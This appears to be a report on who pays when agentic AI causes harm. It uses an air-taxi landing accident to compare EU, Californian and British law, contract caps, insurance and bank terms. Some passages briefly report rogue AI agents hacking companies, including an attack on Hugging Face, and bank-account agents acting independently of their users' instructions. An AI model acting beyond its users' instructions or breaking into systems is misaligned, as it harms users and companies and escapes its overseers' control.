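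The AI Act tries to prevent harm and lets authorities impose fines, but a fine doesn't compensate a passenger, which is a weakness in Kokalari's position. The phone charger is a poor example for the other side, because the new product liability directive already treats software that injures someone much as it treats a charger.

Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. A model under test may not have reached the market or entered service, which is a defence under the directive. Hugging Face could not have used the directive in any case, because it compensates only people. A new law would add most if it covered careless operators, financial losses and harm during testing. Restoring the 2022 proposal would help with evidence against operators, but it would not create a right to compensation for losses that national negligence law excludes.

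### Blaming the AI in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU directive, and most injury law comes from the states. Product liability there can also make a seller pay without proof of carelessness, but American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, but distinguished that design from the ideas expressed in the app's conversations. A coordinator that moves aircraft seems easier to class as a product than a chatbot does, though a trip company could argue that it sold transport, not software.

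Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The trip company, for example, could not argue that the coordinator acted autonomously, but it could argue that the air-taxi operator should have rejected the site.

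Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. The wording seems to cover all three, since each developed or used some AI. It doesn't settle which of them caused the injury, and the passenger needs the joined logs to establish that.

The White House also relies on the courts, preferring lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe. Experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, however, and Congress is drafting bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). After the summer's break-ins, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, also found no clear answer. Liability for the air-taxi accident is easier to assign than in those cases, because the fallback did what the trip company had programmed it to do.

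The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, commented on liability for AI agents in 2026. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the lesson in its title. This principle is easy to apply when one company instructs one agent, but the instructions behind the diversion came from two companies. Judges also can't use it to decide a passenger's lawsuit, because they apply state injury law, not the FTC's views.

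California's lawsuit against OpenAI may be more influential. "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is often the hardest part of a negligence claim against a developer. The state's argument is so far only an allegation, but if a court accepts it, injured people will cite the decision in their own cases.

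### Britain's reliance on existing law

British regulators have chosen to explain existing law before asking for new rules on compensation. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, is a joint statement by the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. It describes their current work and how existing law applies to personal AI agents, such as the passenger's assistant. On 16 November, the DRCF sent ministers a follow-up letter setting out what the regulators expect of firms selling these agents, but neither document gives an injured passenger a new claim.

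Government guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, makes a business responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. This avoids the American difficulty over whether software can be a legal agent, but only for duties under consumer law. If the coordinator misled the passenger about the flight, the trip company could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model vendor. For the injury itself, the passenger would have to claim under contract, negligence or product law.

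The outcome may even depend on where in the United Kingdom the aircraft lands. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* points out that Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive. England, Wales and Scotland still have the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't mention software supplied on its own, so a passenger in Belfast could rely on clearer rules than one in Glasgow.

### The same accident in the EU and California

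The table below assumes that the software entered service after 8 December 2026, that the EU country has passed its law, and that the air-taxi operator counts as a carrier in California.

| Company | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Trip company | Liable without fault if it built or commissioned the coordinator, whose fallback ignored a closure notice; otherwise negligence or contract | Negligence or contract; can't blame the AI's autonomy |
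| Air-taxi operator | Liable as an airline if licensed; liable without fault as a manufacturer if it built its dispatch program and airline rules don't displace the claim; otherwise negligence | Negligence, with a carrier's duty to use the utmost care |
| Supplier of a bought-in dispatch program | Liable without fault if the program should have rejected an old list | The same, if the court treats the program as a product; otherwise negligence |
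| Model vendor | Probably not liable, because the LLM proposed a safe site | Probably not liable, for the same reason |
| Scooter operator | Not liable | Not liable |

The passenger has a good claim in both places, and the trip company is the obvious first defendant. The European claim is simpler where the directive applies, because the passenger can focus on what was wrong with the software without having to show that its makers were careless.

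California gives the passenger better access to evidence than the EU does. Before trial, the passenger can demand documents and testimony from the defendants and subpoena companies that are not part of the case, so the air-taxi operator's log would be available even if the passenger sued only the trip company. In the EU, the directive's disclosure rule applies only to defendants, but its presumptions make a missing log less damaging to the claim.

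The two systems also differ in what one company owes when the other is insolvent. Suppose the passenger claims €100,000 for medical costs and lost income and another €100,000 for pain, the two companies are equally at fault, and the air-taxi operator goes bankrupt. Under the directive, the trip company could have to pay the full €200,000 if both companies are liable and national law allows that sum for pain. In a California negligence case, it could have to pay all of the financial loss but only half of the money for pain, or the equivalent of €150,000 in total.

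### If the language model had chosen the closed site

In the table, the vendor avoids liability because its model performed well. The vendor might avoid paying even if the LLM had read the closure notice and proposed vertiport 7 anyway, and the aircraft had followed the plan.

In the EU, the passenger would have to show that the model itself was defective. The vendor would argue that it sold a general-purpose LLM, that nobody is entitled to expect such a model to be right every time, and that the coordinator's designers should have checked its output. If the court agreed, the defect would be in the coordinator's design. Under a similar rule in American law, the maker of a non-defective component usually isn't liable for harm caused by another company's product unless it took a substantial part in designing that product. AB 316 doesn't affect that argument.

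*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the law of agentic AI still has fundamental liability gaps, especially for model developers. The changed accident shows how such a gap could arise even where product law covers software. The gap may not harm this passenger, who can still collect from the trip company. It becomes serious when the company that deployed the model is bankrupt or uninsured, when the loss is purely financial, or when the developer was testing the model itself, so no other company had deployed it.

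The usual argument against making developers pay compensation more often is that it would discourage useful technology. An article in Lawfare frames this argument around benefits that developers can't charge for. Early driverless cars, for example, may improve until they prevent many accidents, but early customers pay only for their own rides. If developers bear the costs of early failures without receiving the later benefits, they may delay or abandon the work.

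This is a reasonable argument for society to support the technology, but a poor one for leaving the injured passenger to pay for it. Grants or a compensation fund could provide that support instead. The argument is stronger for a developer that did not know its model was landing aircraft, because it could not test for that use or price the risk. Making every vendor liable for every use might also lead vendors to prohibit anything dangerous in their terms and not check how their models are actually used.

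Liability could instead depend on what the developer knew and controlled. A developer that advertised its model for aviation, hid the model's known tendency to ignore closure notices, or replaced a tested model without telling the trip company should have to compensate the passenger. A developer that disclosed the model's error rate and required an independent check of every landing site has a good argument that the company that omitted the check should pay.

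## Dividing the loss between operators and vendors

An injured passenger needs only one solvent company to pay the damages. Once the trip company has paid, it will want the other companies to cover their share. How much it recovers depends on injury law, the contracts it signed before the accident, and whether the other companies still have any money.

### Joint and several liability

Joint and several liability lets the passenger collect the whole loss from any one of the liable companies, while several liability makes each company pay only its own share. The passenger can't collect more than the total loss under either rule. If one company can't pay, the other companies bear its share under joint and several liability, and the passenger bears it under several liability.

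A company that has paid more than its share of a loss can claim the excess from the others liable for it. Lawyers call this contribution. Recourse is a broader term for any right, by law or by contract, to recover a payment from someone else.

The EU's product liability directive leaves recourse between manufacturers largely to national law, with one exception for small suppliers. If a manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product and agrees by contract to waive recourse, it can't recover the compensation it pays from that supplier. The exception doesn't cover large model vendors, which have to rely on their ordinary contract terms.

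### What the companies' contracts change

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another company for certain claims. For example, the air-taxi operator might promise to cover any claim that results from its own outdated vertiport list. The promise depends on the operator's ability to pay, so it is nearly useless if the operator is bankrupt.

A liability cap limits what one company can owe another under their contract. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that the dispatch program rejects closed vertiports. If it is false, the company that received the promise can usually claim damages without proving carelessness.

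A service level is a measurable target, often with a price reduction if the vendor misses it. Service levels for online software usually concern availability, which has little to do with safety. A vendor that promises 99.9% availability can be offline for about 43 minutes a month and still meet the target, even if every answer its software gives is wrong. If it misses the target, a customer billed €8,000 a month might receive a 10% credit, or €800. A more useful service level for the air-taxi trip would require each company to apply closure notices within two minutes.

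Vendors' standard terms leave most of the risk with the customer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms capped liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both vendors promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, but not against claims that a bad answer had injured someone. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

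Vendors can reasonably defend such caps because they charge the same price per word whether a customer uses the model to plan meals or land aircraft, and they may not know which. But the cap depends on the customer's bill, not on the harm the model could do. A travel company that spends about €8,300 a month on an LLM would have a cap of roughly €100,000.

### A claim for €2.0 million

Take the version of the accident in which the LLM itself proposed the closed vertiport, and suppose the passenger's injuries are severe enough for damages of €2.0 million. A court sets the shares of responsibility at 50% for the trip company, 30% for the model vendor and 20% for the air-taxi operator, or €1.0 million, €0.6 million and €0.4 million. The calculation assumes that:

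- all three companies are liable to the passenger, who was not at fault;
- the air-taxi operator is insolvent, has no insurance and pays nothing;
- the vendor's contract caps everything it owes the trip company at €100,000, including contribution; and
- there are no legal costs or interest.

If liability is joint and several and the passenger sues the trip company, the trip company pays €2.0 million. It then recovers €100,000 from the vendor and nothing from the insolvent operator, so it bears €1.9 million: its own €1.0 million, €0.5 million that the cap prevents it from recovering from the vendor, and the operator's €0.4 million. The cap therefore costs the trip company more than the operator's insolvency does.

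More generally, if company $i$ pays damages $D$, its final loss is

$$L_i = D - \sum_{j \neq i} \min(s_j D,\; c_j,\; a_j)$$

where $s_j$ is another company's share, $c_j$ is the cap on what it owes company $i$, and $a_j$ is what it can actually pay, including any insurance.

The passenger could sue the vendor instead. The cap does not bind the passenger, who never agreed to it. The vendor would pay €2.0 million, recover €1.0 million from the trip company and bear the rest. Suing the vendor rather than the trip company thus shifts €0.9 million of the loss to the vendor.

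A vendor can prevent this by having the trip company indemnify it for anything above €100,000. The trip company would then bear €1.9 million whichever of them the passenger sued. A buyer that negotiates only the cap may miss the indemnity, because it is usually in a different clause.

Under several liability, the passenger receives €1.0 million from the trip company and €0.6 million from the vendor, and loses the remaining €0.4 million.

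| Rule | Passenger receives | Trip company bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, trip company pays first | €2.0 million | €1.9 million | €0.1 million |
| Joint and several, vendor pays first | €2.0 million | €1.0 million | €1.0 million |
| Several | €1.6 million | €1.0 million | €0.6 million |
| Several, with an indemnity for the vendor | €1.6 million | €1.5 million | €0.1 million |

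If the cap were worded to cover only breaches of contract, the trip company could still claim the vendor's full €0.6 million as contribution and would bear €1.4 million. Some legal systems also divide an insolvent company's share among the solvent ones. Without a cap, the trip company would then bear €1.25 million and the vendor €0.75 million.

### Insurance and a common fund

Assuming that the air-taxi operator has no insurance may be too pessimistic. EU law requires airlines and other aircraft operators to carry insurance for each passenger, usually at least 250,000 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly €300,000. That minimum would cover only part of the operator's share in this case, and only if the insurer still paid after the operator became insolvent.

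The companies could also set up a common fund that pays the shares of insolvent members. With 40 members, a payment of €0.4 million would cost each of them €10,000.

| Arrangement | Trip company bears, if it pays first under joint and several liability | Passenger receives under several liability |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance or fund | €1.9 million | €1.6 million |
| Operator has €0.3 million of insurance | €1.6 million | €1.9 million |
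| Fund pays the operator's share | €1.5 million | €2.0 million |
| Trip company has €2.0 million of insurance | Its deductible; the insurer bears the rest | €1.6 million |

In the last row, the trip company's insurer normally takes over the company's right to claim from the vendor, and is subject to the same €100,000 cap. An insurer therefore has reason to read the vendor's contract before setting the premium.

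The fund could also pay the €0.5 million that the trip company cannot recover because of the cap, which would reduce the company's loss to €1.0 million. But the other members would then be subsidising a cap that benefits only the vendor. Limiting the fund to insolvency is fairer, and it gives the trip company a reason to negotiate a higher cap.

### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

All of this depends on the insurance covering decisions made with AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion, for any use of AI, in policies that cover directors and professional services. Insurers can choose whether to include such clauses, so a company has to check its own policy.

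An insurance exclusion for generative AI can be hard to apply to a coordinator that combines an LLM with fixed rules. In the original accident, the LLM proposed a safe site and a fixed rule chose the closed one. The trip company would argue that generative AI did not cause the injury. The insurer might reply that the coordinator as a whole relied on an LLM, and that the exclusion covers any harm connected with it. The log entry showing which component chose the site could then be worth €1.9 million to the trip company.

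Insurers have good reason to worry about LLMs in particular, because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 trip companies, each with a 1% chance of a €2.0 million claim in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If instead a single faulty model update causes them all, there is a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once. Claims average €20 million a year in both cases, but to cover a bad year the insurer needs about €40 million in the first case and €2.0 billion in the second.

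Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard.

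These policies could encourage testing, since an insurer can't tell whether a system has got worse without knowing how well it worked before. But a policy that pays only when performance falls below an agreed level may not cover harm from the system's usual errors. If the vendor's model has always misread one closure notice in a thousand, and one of those errors leads to an injury, the system has still performed as expected, so the trip company also needs liability insurance.

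Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether a company that deploys an agent should be strictly liable for it. They warn that imposing such liability before companies have practical ways to manage and insure the exposure could discourage them from using agents at all. That is a reason to introduce liability and insurance together, but not to leave the loss with the passenger, who is even less able to insure against a faulty coordinator.

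### The party best placed to prevent the harm

A common principle for dividing losses is that the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply should bear the loss. Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and later writers call that party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose the annual chance of a €2.0 million accident is 4%, and the trip company can reduce it to 2.5% by paying €20,000 a year for an independent check of every landing site. The check is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of €30,000 a year. The trip company has a financial reason to buy it if it bears the whole loss, but not if it bears only half, because it would then save only €15,000 a year.

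The principle works less well when several companies can help prevent the loss. Suppose the vendor can reduce the chance by a further percentage point, preventing an average loss of €20,000 a year, if it spends €5,000 a year on testing how its model reads closure notices. If the trip company bears the whole loss, the vendor saves nothing by testing. If the vendor bears a 30% share with no cap, it saves €6,000 a year and runs the tests. With its €100,000 cap, it saves only €1,000 a year, which is less than the tests cost, so it doesn't run them.

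If the two companies' shares of the loss add up to 100%, they can't both bear all of it. There are two partial solutions. The trip company can pay the vendor €5,000 to run the tests, as long as it can check that the vendor ran them. Or the contract can set a specific standard for each company and move the loss to whichever one falls short. The vendor then has a strong reason to test, even though the trip company bears the loss when both companies meet their standards.

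Insolvency weakens any rule for dividing the loss. A company with assets of €50,000 loses no more from a €2 million claim than from a €50,000 claim, so the threat of liability does little to make it more careful. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer charges careless companies more.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies the closely related question of who should decide whether an agent may use a person's online account. In its economic model, the user invests in setting up and monitoring the agent, the agent provider in making it reliable, and the platform in security and fraud prevention. Each party's investments also benefit the others.

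The paper compares three arrangements for deciding which agents can use a platform. If the platform can exclude any agent, users and providers invest too little, because the platform can shut them out after they have invested. If users can admit any agent, providers spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and third parties. Under the third, certified delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet verifiable standards for authorisation, security and auditing, but can refuse others.

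Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate the comparison using assumed values, so the results don't show how large these effects are in practice. Zhang and Xu also find that the best arrangement depends on the setting. Platform control is more attractive when the main concern is protecting infrastructure, identity or third parties, which is more true of air traffic than of online shopping.

The model allocates control rather than losses, but it shows a weakness in the best-placed-party principle. Who can prevent a harm depends partly on who has the right to refuse the agent. If the air-taxi operator must accept requests from every certified coordinator, it cannot refuse to deal with a bad one, so the coordinator's owner should bear more of the loss from a bad request. If the operator chooses to accept an uncertified coordinator, its claim to compensation is weaker. In both cases, the operator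 should still be responsible for landing at a site that its own software could have rejected.

### Banks and their customers' agents

Some American banks are already assigning the loss to the customer. Agents log in with the customer's password, which most banks prohibit. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major banks had found such agents in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

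According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan warned on 13 October that a customer who gives an agent their login details would bear any losses. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports only that executives said customers "could" face liability. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) also uses "could" in reporting similar warnings from all three banks. A particular customer's liability would depend on the account agreement and consumer law, because a warning on an earnings call is not a contract term.

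Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The bank can also block such tools. The full clause, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), says that customers use an agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK". The update also makes customers responsible when someone they have let into their account acts through the bank's own AI tools.

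The rule extends one that the bank already had for people. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version) makes customers responsible for transactions by anyone they authorise, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. But a customer who could sue a careless human delegate can't sue an AI agent.

Federal law may limit these terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act restricts what consumers owe for unauthorised transfers, and a contract can't waive that protection. But if a customer gives someone their login, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. It is unclear how this rule applies to software, or to an agent that a criminal has taken over.

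The customer is well placed to prevent some of these losses, having chosen the agent and decided whether to share a password. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions, which weakens the case for making the bank pay. But even without knowing this, a bank can delay a large payment or offer read-only access, which can't be used to move money. Banks are already moving towards read-only access, and JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way for agents to connect.

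Other companies have found ways to let agents do more. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets outside AI models prepare trades, but requires the user to approve each one and doesn't let the models withdraw money. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a protocol that personal agents would use to identify themselves to companies. A bank that can recognise an agent can set stricter limits on it, which makes it harder for the bank to argue that only the customer could have prevented a loss.

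The company that built the agent may be better placed than the bank or the customer to prevent such losses, since only it can correct the agent's behaviour for every user. It isn't a party to the bank's terms, so they can't make it pay. The customer has to claim against it separately, under terms that probably cap its liability. If the cap equals a year's fees, a customer who pays \$20 a month and loses \$40,000 can recover only \$240. The EU directive would not help either, because the loss is purely financial.

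### Clauses for a federation agreement

An agreement among all the companies can avoid this problem by including the party that a series of two-party contracts leaves out. Reid and colleagues note that misaligned incentives between companies cause new kinds of failure. Financial clauses are one of the few ways the companies can change those incentives.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The trip company pays an injured passenger first and then recovers from the others | The companies send the passenger from one to the next |
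| A neutral expert sets provisional shares by an agreed method within 90 days | The company that paid runs out of money while the others dispute their shares |
| Each member has insurance that expressly covers decisions made with AI, and reports any change to it | A member turns out to have no cover after the accident |
| Caps are at least as high as the required insurance and don't limit contribution for injuries | One company bears losses that another caused and could have insured |
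| A common fund pays the shares of insolvent members | A bankruptcy leaves the passenger or the solvent members with the loss |
| Each member warrants specific safety functions, such as rejecting closed vertiports | Two companies each rely on the other to make a check |
| Members give notice before they change a model, prompt or rule, and allow time for testing | An update makes a previously safe combination dangerous |
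| Members immediately report any suspension, and the agreement ranks their overseers | A fleet keeps following instructions from a faulty coordinator, or receives contradictory orders |
| A custodian releases all logs together, and the expert may assume the worst about a missing log | A company reduces its share by hiding evidence |
| Members impose the same duties on their suppliers | The model vendor stays outside the agreement and keeps its €100,000 cap |
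| Insurance and log duties continue for several years after a member leaves | A company leaves before the claim arrives |

The clause that makes the trip company pay first needs the most safeguards. Without the clauses on insurance, caps and the fund, it would make the trip company everyone else's insurer. The companies should also state that paying first is not an admission of fault, or the trip company may delay payment to avoid seeming to admit it.

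The clause on suppliers will be the hardest to obtain. A small trip company has little influence over a large model vendor, which may refuse to change its standard terms. The trip company can then look for another vendor, buy more insurance, or use the LLM only for decisions that ordinary software can check. If it accepts the cap, it should treat the uncovered loss as part of the price of the model. In the example, the uncovered loss is €0.5 million for a single severe injury.

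None of these clauses can reduce what the passenger may claim, because the passenger hasn't signed the agreement. But an agreement that requires members to deny liability until the shares are settled could delay payment to the passenger for years.

Before they sign, the companies can test the draft by working through the €2.0 million claim with a different company insolvent each time. If the vendor accepts a cap of €1.0 million for injuries and the fund covers insolvent members, the trip company pays €2.0 million and recovers €0.6 million from the vendor and €0.4 million from the fund, leaving it to bear its own €1.0 million share. If the trip company is insolvent, somebody else has to pay the passenger first and the fund needs €1.0 million instead of €0.4 million, so a fund sized only for the smallest member's failure would run out.
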